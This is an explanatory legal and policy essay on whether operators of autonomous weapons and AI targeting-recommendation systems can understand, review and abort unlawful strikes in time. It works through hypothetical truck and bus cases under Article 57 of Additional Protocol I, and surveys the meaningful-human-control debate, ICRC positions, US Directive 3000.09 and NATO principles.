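# Whether operators can understand and review an AI weapon's outputs in time to stop an unlawful attack

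## What the requirement says and where it came from

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets to a person, who decides whether to attack. Armed forces use both. Many governments, lawyers and campaigners hold that the people who use these systems must be able to see what the system is doing, understand it, and intervene before it causes a violation of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In late 2026, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported, they agreed to continue the talks for two more years without deciding whether any new rules will be binding.

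In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a system watching a road identifies a truck as a military vehicle and begins an attack on it. Before the weapon arrives, the truck pulls over and a family climbs into the back. The one person at the screen has a few seconds to notice the family, realise that identifying the truck as a military vehicle is no longer enough to justify the strike, decide that the strike must not go ahead, and stop it.

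The strike stops only if five conditions hold for the operator, meaning the person who activates, supervises or approves the system's actions. (The commander, who plans or orders the attack, may be someone else in another place.)

1. The relevant information reaches the operator. Here that means pictures of people getting into the truck, and recent ones.
2. The operator understands it, which includes knowing roughly why the software marked this truck and what the software cannot detect, such as passengers.
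3. The operator has time to judge it.
4. The operator has authority to refuse, without first having to find a superior who agrees.
5. The operator has a working means of stopping the attack: a command, a link that carries it, and a weapon that can still respond.

To stop an unlawful strike, an operator needs both enough information to recognise it and a way to abort it in time. An operator whose screen shows only a coloured box around a truck can't tell whether to press the abort button, and even complete information doesn't help once the missile is beyond recall.

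### The legal rules at stake

Three IHL rules apply to the truck. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. If the truck belonged to a farmer and the software mistook it for an army vehicle, it is a civilian object, and distinction protects it whether or not anyone is aboard.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An army truck remains a military objective even with a family in the back, so the operator has to weigh the expected harm to the family against the military value of destroying the truck, and no formula determines when that harm becomes excessive.

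Precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The duty to cancel or suspend is the closest existing law to the requirement, though lawyers disagree about how much live review it demands.

### Approval, veto and no supervision

If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval won't attack, but one that attacks unless vetoed will. The operator can't stop an unsupervised weapon from attacking once it is running, so the person who switches it on has to make all the judgments in advance.

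A decision-support system only suggests a target, such as a name or a set of coordinates, to a person who may then order a strike with a separate weapon. To the operator, this can look just like a weapon awaiting approval, since in both cases a suggestion appears and someone accepts or rejects it. But once a strike is approved, stopping it depends on the bomb or missile used, and the software that proposed the target may have no connection to that weapon. Both types of system were common well before the current wave of AI. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes a count of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 were autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, and 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator.

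The roboticist Noel Sharkey set out the best-known grading of these arrangements in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He adapted its five levels from engineering research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. Two other members of the committee, Amoroso and Tamburrini, later reworded the scale slightly in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* and judged part of it differently.

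| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Amoroso and Tamburrini's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal, given full awareness, time to deliberate and a way to abort | Default |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible exception, for instance where planners have already chosen the target |
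| 4 | A program selects and attacks; a person supervises and can abort | Unacceptable | Possible exception for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, even though the weapon asks permission every time, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. He cites an experiment with a missile-control interface as evidence. He is also concerned about automation bias at level 2, though less so, because a busy operator may simply take the top suggestion if the program ranks them.

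Sharkey's case against level 4, the short veto, starts from psychology. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Deliberate reasoning takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it, so an operator with a few seconds to veto an attack is left with automatic reasoning. According to Sharkey, people reasoning automatically suppress doubt and lean towards believing whatever someone has suggested to them. They invent causes and intentions to fit scraps of information, so that farm workers loading rakes onto a truck become fighters loading rifles. They also ignore missing evidence, so a man firing a rifle looks hostile until somebody looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats.

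Sharkey also objects to the default at level 4. An operator who is unsure and does nothing lets the attack go ahead, whereas IHL contains presumptions that favour civilians. Giving the operator ten minutes to veto the strike on the truck would greatly weaken the psychological objection about hurried reasoning, but not this one, because doing nothing would still let the attack go ahead.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept level 4 for a narrow class of defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets, such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. They say human control should act as a fail-safe that prevents breaches of IHL, make someone accountable, and keep decisions about life and property with a moral agent. In their view, a milder form of control can still achieve this when the weapon's job is narrow enough. That seems sensible, but it fits poorly with the idea of the human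 as a fail-safe, because a supervisor will not catch many mistakes when a rocket is seconds away. The safety of civilians near such a system depends mostly on what it shoots at and where its owners have put it.

### How the requirement took shape

Early campaigning was about a ban, with little on what good control would consist of. In the report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2012) warned of "fully autonomous weapons" that might arrive within 20 to 30 years, and judged that such weapons would be inconsistent with IHL. (IHRC is Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which has written many of the campaign's legal papers.)

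The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate the following spring with *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British NGO Article 36, which was criticising a gap in British policy. A minister had told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensors, and said this could be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the IHL principles. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little.

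Its own proposal had three requirements: the operator and the planners must have adequate information, the operator must start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible must be accountable for the outcome. The information had to include why any specific object had been suggested as a target, so the proposal required reasons from the beginning, but it did not include a means of stopping the attack.

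Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum to the Geneva delegates that November, described a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else. Such a person is "in the loop" in the engineering sense but controls nothing that matters. A more realistic example was the sensor-fused artillery shell. A commander chooses an area and fires, and the shell searches that area for something that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a vehicle engine, which could also come from a tractor or a school bus. Article 36 argued that if the area is small and the time short, the commander can know what else is there and can suspend or cancel the attack if necessary. But it also said that the commander has no further say over what a shell strikes once it is on its way, so with this weapon the commander can cancel only before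 firing. At the same meeting, Human Rights Watch (2013) took up the phrase and called for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions".

Sharkey's committee set a much stricter standard in May 2014, and his later guidelines repeat it almost word for word. The committee said the commander or operator should be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, be able to perceive and react to any change since the planning stage, take an active mental part, have enough time to deliberate, and have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Of all the early versions, this one fits the truck case best, because the family boarding the truck is a change since the planning stage.

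It also drew the sharpest reply, from Horowitz and Scharre (2015) in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They objected that soldiers have lacked perfect real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that a stone can't be called back once thrown. They argued that a definition almost no weapon in history could meet cannot isolate what is new about autonomy. They asked instead how people control weapons that nobody complains about. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, using only information from sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that engage incoming missiles under human supervision, without approval for each shot.

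They drew three components from those cases: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have sufficient information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know of the target, weapon and context; and designers, testers and trainers have done enough to make the weapon controllable. This version replaces "full" with "sufficient" and drops the duty to be able to abort after launch. Even so, it was more a description of present practice than a proposal. A month later, CNAS (2015) told the UN talks that it took no position on whether the talks should adopt the concept.

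Horowitz and Scharre are right about the history, and a rule that outlawed artillery shells would not be adopted. But a thrown stone is a poor comparison for an autonomous weapon. The thrower picks a specific target, and their information is only a second or two old when the stone lands. Someone who launches a weapon to search an area for hours picks only a type of target, and many people may enter the area during the search.

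Article 36 (2016) found a way to take account of both points. It named four elements of control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, the last meaning that practical users can understand how it works;
- accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability.

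Article 36 tied the need for intervention to how long a weapon operates. Information about an area becomes outdated, and users have less control over a system that covers a larger area or runs for longer, so a system that operates for a long time may need some means of stopping it. On this view, a loitering weapon probably needs an abort function, while a shell does not. Article 36 also insisted that control apply to each attack. Otherwise, a military could call a week of strikes across a province one "attack" and assess its legality only once.

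Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), published the same month, made the legal case and also demanded human control over selecting and engaging targets in individual attacks. It argued that the ability to intervene matters for punishing unlawful attacks as well as preventing them. International criminal law holds commanders liable for what they could have prevented or punished, so a commander who cannot prevent a machine's acts may escape liability for them. A commander with meaningful control would have "knowledge of the decision-making process and the ability to prevent unlawful attacks". The paper called for a ban on weapons without such control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) defended the word "control" as stronger and broader than "judgment" or "intervention",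 which a few states preferred. In the same year, Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) made understanding part of the proposed ban, which would cover complex systems whose machine-learning algorithms would produce "unpredictable or inexplicable effects". Some governments were moving in a similar direction. At talks in September 2020, states named explainability, predictability, reliability and limits on time and area among the elements of human control, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021).

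The ICRC drew on civilian engineering. After a meeting with robotics experts in 2018, it concluded that supervising an autonomous system requires continuous situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls. These are close to the conditions for saving the family in the truck, except that "awareness" covers both information and understanding. The ICRC called supervision and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for autonomous weapons, but warned in the same passage that even these are "no panacea". Operators trust the machine too much or lose track of its state, and some come to feel that responsibility has passed to it. Sometimes intervening is itself dangerous, as when a pilot who has lost track of the situation takes over from an autopilot in mid-air. As one remedy, the ICRC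 suggested designing the weapon so that it always alerts the operator and leaves enough time for intervention or authorisation before it starts an attack. That would rule out the version of level 4 that Sharkey objected to, in which the operator has only a few seconds, but would allow a slower one.

None of these lists includes the authority to refuse as a separate item. It is implicit in Sharkey's scale, which includes a supervisor who can override the program, but the ICRC's "mechanism" is a piece of equipment. An operator may have a stop button and enough time to press it, yet feel unable to do so because of orders or a superior's impatience.

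The gap matters more now that the demand has spread to software that only recommends. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) covers decision support, not autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign call for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until, among other things, states ensure that the speed and scale of operations stay "within the cognitive capacities of users" and that systems are explainable and traceable, so that someone can later reconstruct how an output was produced. Human Rights Watch argues that decision-makers need training, information, time and procedures that let them exercise judgement, and that life-and-death decisions must not become automated in practice while a person still formally makes them. With these tools, a person must still approve an attack, but the danger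 is that approval becomes a habit. An abort switch on the weapon does little for an operator who never had the time or authority to refuse.

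## Does the law of war require live review?

No treaty explicitly requires a person to watch an autonomous weapon while it operates. Lawyers who think IHL already requires this derive the duty from older rules, chiefly Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on attacks.

1. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must hold back if they expect excessive harm to civilians.
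2. If it becomes apparent later that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.
3. These duties belong to people, who cannot hand them over to a machine.
4. With an autonomous weapon, the facts that make a strike unlawful may arise or come to light after a person has activated it.
5. So a person must be able to learn of those facts, understand them and stop the weapon in time.

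Even if the first four statements are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. People can have a duty to act when something becomes apparent without having a duty to look for it or to own a weapon they can stop. The argument also needs the premise that attackers must remain able to find out that an attack is unlawful and to stop it. Most of the legal dispute is about whether IHL imposes that duty.

Suppose an army has requisitioned a company's buses to carry soldiers to the front. At noon, an enemy commander launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until its software finds a target and then dives on it. This one can search ten kilometres of road for six hours and will strike any vehicle that matches the shape and heat of those buses. At 2:00 the army returns one bus to the company. By 2:10 the bus is full of civilians, and at 2:20 the munition dives on it.

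The bus raises a different legal problem from the army truck, which remained a military objective even with a family in the back. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Unlike a tank, which meets the first condition by its nature, a bus meets it only by its use, so this one was a civilian object once the army gave it back.

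### Before the launch

Article 57(2)(a) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks.

The duty to verify is demanding, but it doesn't require certainty. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads it as covering how an army gathers, assesses and circulates information. An army need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. If time passes between the plan and the attack, it must update its information. Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, criticises American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 because the attackers were not sure whom they were striking. They had located some targets by tracing satellite phones, which someone else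 might have been carrying.

This duty applies directly to decision-support systems. Whoever approves a recommended target is deciding on an attack, so the law already requires human review. According to Quéguiner, decision-makers may rely on intelligence without having seen the target, but they are accountable for wrong decisions they make through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. He accepts faster procedures for targets that appear suddenly, as long as the procedures still allow real precautions. He notes that in Iraq, estimates of civilian harm reportedly worked fairly well for planned targets but much less well for sudden ones.

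"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. States wrote that definition into treaties on mines and incendiary weapons, and lawyers apply it to Article 57. It makes the duties flexible, since a check that is easy from a headquarters with clear video may be impossible for a unit under fire.

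The Protocol also says that, in case of doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. A bus is surely such an object. The presumption can't apply to every trace of uncertainty, or nobody could ever attack, but it obliges attackers who are seriously unsure to find out more or hold back.

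Software can easily miss the doubt that matters here, which is whether the passengers are soldiers or commuters. If the munition's software reports a 95% match, that figure measures how closely the vehicle resembles one of the requisitioned buses. It could be right about the model and colour and contain no information about who is on board, so raising the threshold to 99% wouldn't help.

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol, but the ICRC's study of customary law lists the main duties of Article 57 as customary. Customary law is unwritten and binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. According to the ICRC's online casebook, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities also apply in conflicts that are not between states. Customary law may be weaker than the Protocol when there is doubt about whether a target is civilian. The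 ICRC attributes the presumption of civilian status to the Protocol, and describes the general rule as requiring an assessment of whether there are enough indications to justify an attack.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the duties to verify targets and choose weapons, this duty does not specify who must act. It also does not specify to whom the problem must be apparent.

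If the munition's operator sees civilians boarding the bus at 2:10 and has a working abort command, the operator must use it. But the only people who see them may be the crew of another unit's surveillance drone, who can't stop the munition and may not know it exists. The better reading is that the army as a whole must do what is feasible to get the crew's report to someone who can act on it, because an army could otherwise avoid the duty by keeping its operators ignorant. That reading also fits Quéguiner's view that verification includes circulating information quickly.

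If the munition's own camera records the passengers but transmits nothing, the danger has not become apparent to anyone. The same is nearly true if the operator receives the picture but sees only a row of warm blobs. A fact can become apparent only to someone who understands it, so Article 57 depends on understanding, although the word does not appear in it.

Whether attackers must keep looking for new information is more contested. On the narrow reading, they need only act on what they happen to learn, and the word "if" supports this. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, defends the broad reading. The ICRC says attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It adds that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own, citing the continuing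 duty to cancel as evidence.

Article 57(1) also supports the broad reading. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, a wider category than attacks that includes troop movements and manoeuvres before combat. Quéguiner argues that this is a legal duty in its own right, though many treat it as a preamble. If he is right, a commander with a working video link can't launch the munition at noon and ignore the link until six. But "constant care" is much weaker support for a duty to put a video link on every weapon.

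### Weapons that nobody can recall

Horowitz and Scharre raised the most obvious objection to live review, which is that armies have always used weapons they can't call back. These include artillery shells and many "fire-and-forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the operator after launch. McFarland observes in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that the law often allows such weapons, and also allows some mines that lie unsupervised for long periods. If Article 57 required every weapon to have an abort function, ordinary artillery would be illegal, which no state believes.

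The objection defeats the claim that IHL always requires a means of intervention. Article 57(2)(b) states the duty to cancel without the word "feasible", but the ICRC's customary version requires parties to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, and that is the only workable reading. A gun crew doesn't break the law by failing to stop a shell in flight, because it has no way to do so.

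But a shell, like a thrown stone, lands soon after its user has chosen where to send it, whereas the munition had been circling for two hours when the bus changed hands. Mines are a closer comparison, since they also wait for something to set them off, and states have not been content to leave them to the general rules. The ICRC lists the results:

- In 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them.
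- In 1996, they required fencing, monitoring and time limits for some landmines.
- In 1997, many of them banned mines that a person sets off.
- In 2008, the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempted certain weapons from its ban, on conditions that include having fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a single object and able to destroy or deactivate itself.

The ICRC sees these treaties as models for regulating autonomous weapons. A sceptic could reply that states needed new treaties because the general rules did not already impose such limits. I think the sceptic is right about existing law. The ICRC concedes that existing IHL doesn't answer every question about autonomous weapons and that states disagree about which limits follow from it.

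The duty to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm is a more promising basis for requiring live review. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse a failure to take a precaution that another available weapon would have made feasible, and that the law may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene. On this view, the commander might not be excused just because the munition had no radio link and nobody could have stopped it at 2:15.

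So before the launch, the commander has to consider which precautions are feasible with all the means available. If the store holds two similar munitions, only one of them has a video link and an abort command, and the link works along that road, choosing the other is hard to justify. If the enemy is jamming radio signals there, the link adds little, and the commander has to consider other methods, a shorter mission, or not attacking.

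This argument supplies the missing premise, but only for some attacks. It doesn't clearly oblige an army to buy weapons with abort functions, just as the duty to verify doesn't oblige it to buy advanced reconnaissance equipment. The ICRC goes further, saying that designers need to let users monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time, and that any weapon without this feature must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. This rule is sensible, but Article 57 doesn't clearly contain it.

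### When a six-hour attack begins

The duties in Article 57(2) apply to "attacks", so a lot seems to depend on when the attack on the bus began. The ICRC says it began at noon, because in its view an attack starts when a human activates the weapon. It also considers it a separate attack each time a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object.

At noon, the commander must therefore judge whether every strike that might occur along ten kilometres of road over six hours would be lawful, allowing for every reasonably foreseeable change. The duty to cancel also applies throughout the two hours and twenty minutes before the munition dives on the bus, because the attack is already under way.

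An opponent of live review could defend the unsupervised weapon by dating the attack from 2:20, when the software matched the bus to its target profile, but this defense would be awkward. The duty to cancel would then cover only the final dive. However, the two hours before it would count as preparation, during which the army must keep its information about the target current, and the commander last verified the target at noon.

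The opponent could also treat the whole six-hour mission as one attack. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, say that attackers should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when strikes are closely linked, as when several loitering munitions destroy the radars of a single air-defence system, but says the attack must be a finite event. However, treating the mission as one attack only affects how attackers weigh civilian harm against military gain. It can't justify directing a strike at a civilian bus, because no amount of military advantage makes a civilian object a lawful target.

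The ICRC's reasoning is weak where it says that people can make their legal assessments only before activation because an autonomous weapon needs no human intervention afterwards. An operator can still supervise such a weapon by video link and reassess the bus at 2:15, and the ICRC calls for exactly that kind of supervision later in its paper. Its comparison with mines is more persuasive, because under the 1996 protocol several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

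### Could software do the checking?

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that these duties do not require human judgement at the point of targeting. In his view, Article 57 prescribes an analysis that weapons may one day perform as well as people or better, so the right question is whether an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. He adds that the states negotiating in Geneva have never agreed that IHL requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets.

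His case would be stronger if the munition in the bus example had an excellent infrared camera and software that could distinguish a bus full of commuters from one full of soldiers, and if it turned away whenever the result was uncertain. It could make this check a fraction of a second before it was too late to turn away, when an operator's decision would already be several seconds old. If the munition made fewer mistakes than operators do, requiring a human check could get more civilians killed.

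The ICRC replies that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that a technical feature can't by itself satisfy their duty to take precautions. The words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" support this reply. But Jensen could accept that people bear the duty and still say that they can fulfill it by using good software, much as they use radar. Jensen and the ICRC would then disagree about what users must know before they rely on the software.

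The ICRC says users must understand an AI weapon's sensors, its target profile, its likely effects in the circumstances, its risk of error, and how it reacts to deception. They need this knowledge just as someone who uses a laser-guided bomb needs to know that smoke can interfere with the laser. Without it, using the weapon is like firing blind. The ICRC also says a weapon is likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can alter it after activation, or if it is a complex swarm whose behaviour users can predict only in terms of probabilities.

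The last claim goes too far. Gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land in a given place, and the standard is whether the spread is well known and small enough. Software that stays fixed after thorough testing may meet that standard, while software that changes during the mission probably won't. Either way, the standard mostly requires understanding before launch. It doesn't give the operator a legal right to a reason for every match the software makes in flight.

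Jensen's argument depends on a level of performance that he says weapons may reach in the future. Better cameras would help with the bus, but they can't capture some of the evidence, which might be an intercepted order returning the bus to its company or a local official's phone call. The weapon's software can't take account of this evidence unless someone provides it.

McFarland takes a position between the two. He agrees that IHL doesn't specify any type or amount of human intervention, but argues that people keep their existing duties and so must be able to intervene enough to fulfil them. They need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does. He treats this as risk management, in which people have to monitor for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely, and respond to them. The risks include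 software that fails in conditions its designers didn't plan for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop.

I think this is the best account of existing law. It explains why a torpedo fired at a warship may need no abort function while a munition hunting buses probably does. Its weakness is that "enough" is vague, so two lawyers could accept all of McFarland's argument and still disagree about whether the commander could launch at noon.

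### The human rights argument

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) start by granting most of Jensen's position. They assume that autonomous weapons can follow IHL at least as well as soldiers can, but still argue for human control.

Shany and Shereshevsky's reason is that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, but he chose not to. They value the possibility of such a choice, and think human dignity suffers when a weapon removes it. They define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement.

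If this argument works, it supports more live review than Article 57 does. At 1:00 the bus is full of soldiers, so a strike on it could well be lawful, in which case Article 57 would not require anyone to cancel it. Shany and Shereshevsky would still want someone to be able to spare the soldiers.

Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that turning this into law is difficult. They find no explicit requirement in IHL, so they rely on the right to life in human rights law. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, interpreted that right as including a life with dignity. It said states should not put autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement into operation unless they have established that using them respects the right to life. IHL usually prevails over human rights law on targeting because it is more specific. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that IHL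 does not address this aspect of dignity, which leaves room for human rights law to govern it.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that the resulting obligation is "itself in doubt", and that a large enough reduction in suffering could override it. They would prefer states to write new rules. Older weapons again pose a problem for the argument, since someone who fires a long-range missile at a barracks can't change their mind when it is halfway there. Unlike the commander at noon, though, that person chose those particular soldiers as the target. The argument has less force against decision-support systems, because a person still chooses whether to attack, a distinction they draw themselves.

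### Limits set in advance

The main alternative to live review is to restrict the weapon before launch so that little is left to review. The ICRC wants states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow only targets that are military by nature, which would have ruled out using the munition to find and attack buses.

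Armies already do much of this. The ICRC says they typically use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. Jensen cites the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. It can stay in the air for up to nine hours, but an enemy military radar is unlikely to become a civilian object in that time.

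Limits can replace intervention when the facts that matter will probably stay the same until the strike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the buses are in army use at launch and return to civilian use at a constant random rate, after 12 hours on average. The chance that a given bus has changed status after *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/12), which is about 39% after six hours and 1.4% after ten minutes. Cutting a six-hour mission to ten minutes could therefore protect more people than adding a tired supervisor to it, though some risk would remain.

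| Target | What may change after launch | Can advance limits replace intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Warship or military radar far from civilians | Little that affects its legal status | Largely, if the area stays clear |
| Army truck on a public road | Civilians may come near or climb aboard | Only if the attackers can keep civilians away |
| Requisitioned bus | It may return to civilian use | Only for a very short mission, with good reason to expect no change |
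| Soldiers | They may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight | No |

Restricting target types can ensure that the truck is an army truck, but a family could still climb into it, so the commander also needs to limit the area. When the targets are soldiers, even live review may fail, because a person can go from lawful target to protected in seconds. The ICRC gives the example of someone laying down a rifle to surrender, whose movements a sensor may not distinguish from those of someone preparing to fire.

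The commander's launch at noon may have been unlawful from the start. If it was foreseeable that the army would return some buses that afternoon, or that other civilian buses of the same model would use the road, the commander had no adequate basis for treating every match as a military objective. In that case, watching the video feed would not make the launch lawful. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes.

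Suppose instead that the commander had closed the road to civilians, had reliable intelligence that the army would keep every bus for a week, and set a limit of three hours. The launch might then have been lawful, and the early return of one bus might have been a surprise. In that case, only intervention could save the passengers. A self-destruct timer is also a limit, but one set for 3:00 would not protect a bus that the munition hits at 2:20. Limits deal with changes that the commander can foresee, and an operator may catch some of the others. But limits still work when the enemy jams the link or the operator looks away.

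### What the operator knew

An unlawful strike is not necessarily a crime. A state can be responsible for violating Article 57 even if nobody intended to hit civilians, but criminal responsibility depends much more on what individuals knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians or civilian objects a crime. A conviction generally requires intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked them. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted as including recklessness but not negligence.

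The case could therefore depend on what the operator understood at 2:15. If the operator recognised the passengers as civilians, had a working abort command and deliberately let the munition continue, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of intent, though lawyers might dispute whether failing to stop an attack counts as directing it. An operator who honestly mistook the warm blobs on the screen for soldiers lacked that intent, even if the mistake was careless. An operator who wasn't watching may have been negligent and could face military discipline, but negligence is usually not enough for a war crime.

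If the munition had no link, the operator could not stop the attack, so the question is whether the commander is liable for the decision made at noon. A commander who knew that the army returned buses every afternoon, and was virtually certain that the munition would hit one, would face a serious risk of conviction. A commander who merely should have known would be harder to convict. Command responsibility covers commanders who should have known about crimes and failed to prevent them, but only crimes by subordinates, and a munition is not a subordinate in that sense. Human Rights Watch and IHRC warned of this kind of gap when they argued that a commander without control might escape liability.

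This gives operators and commanders an incentive to prefer confusing displays, which protect the operator from blame. A display that clearly identifies civilians gives the operator a chance to save them, but it also gives a prosecutor evidence if the operator doesn't. The law partly counters this incentive. Quéguiner cites the view that bombing on mere suspicion can be a war crime, because a lack of information is then no excuse. Many national courts also treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it, although international criminal law is less settled on this point.

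The same problem arises when a person approves a target that software has recommended. The person can say they trusted the system if the screen showed only a name and a score, but that defence is much weaker if the screen also showed that the recommendation rested on a phone that had changed hands the day before. Either way, a court would need a reliable record of what was on the screen when the person approved the target.

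## What governments have agreed and written into policy

Government policies on live review include orders to a single country's armed forces, which a later defence minister can rewrite, and non-binding declarations. The longest text, which diplomats in Geneva adopted on 4 September 2026 after three years of work, isn't law either. The choice of verb matters in all of these documents, because "must" and "will" express obligations while "should" expresses advice. The Geneva drafts used "should" for nearly every measure that would help an operator stop an unlawful strike.

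### The American directive and the allied principles

The United States has the most detailed rules about an operator's screen. Its defence department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its central rule is that designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

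In the truck case, these clauses would give the operator a readable screen and a stopping procedure they know, but not necessarily a picture of the family. A status display can correctly show that the weapon is armed, on course and in radio contact while people climb into the truck. The interface clauses also don't specify how quickly deactivation must happen, and switching off a launcher doesn't recall a missile already in flight.

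Another clause requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. The limit is set in advance, and human review is the fallback. The clause would not have protected the passengers on the requisitioned bus, because the commander intended the munition to spend six hours searching for targets.

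The United States wanted the word "appropriate" to be flexible. In a paper for the 2018 talks in Geneva, it argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation. It also preferred "judgment" to "control", because an operator may control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement if they only press a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. Article 36 had used nearly the same example to argue for meaningful human control. Both were worried about operators approving strikes by reflex, but they disagreed about which word would better guard against it.

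Senior officials must also review and approve most new autonomous weapons, once before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks are exempt. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also allow roughly this class of systems. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive is department policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress or any other government.

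NATO's principles of responsible use, which the alliance adopted with its AI strategy in 2021, are shorter and broader, covering all military AI, including software that only recommends targets. Under the "explainability and traceability" principle, AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent. Under another, people will be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system when it behaves in unintended ways.

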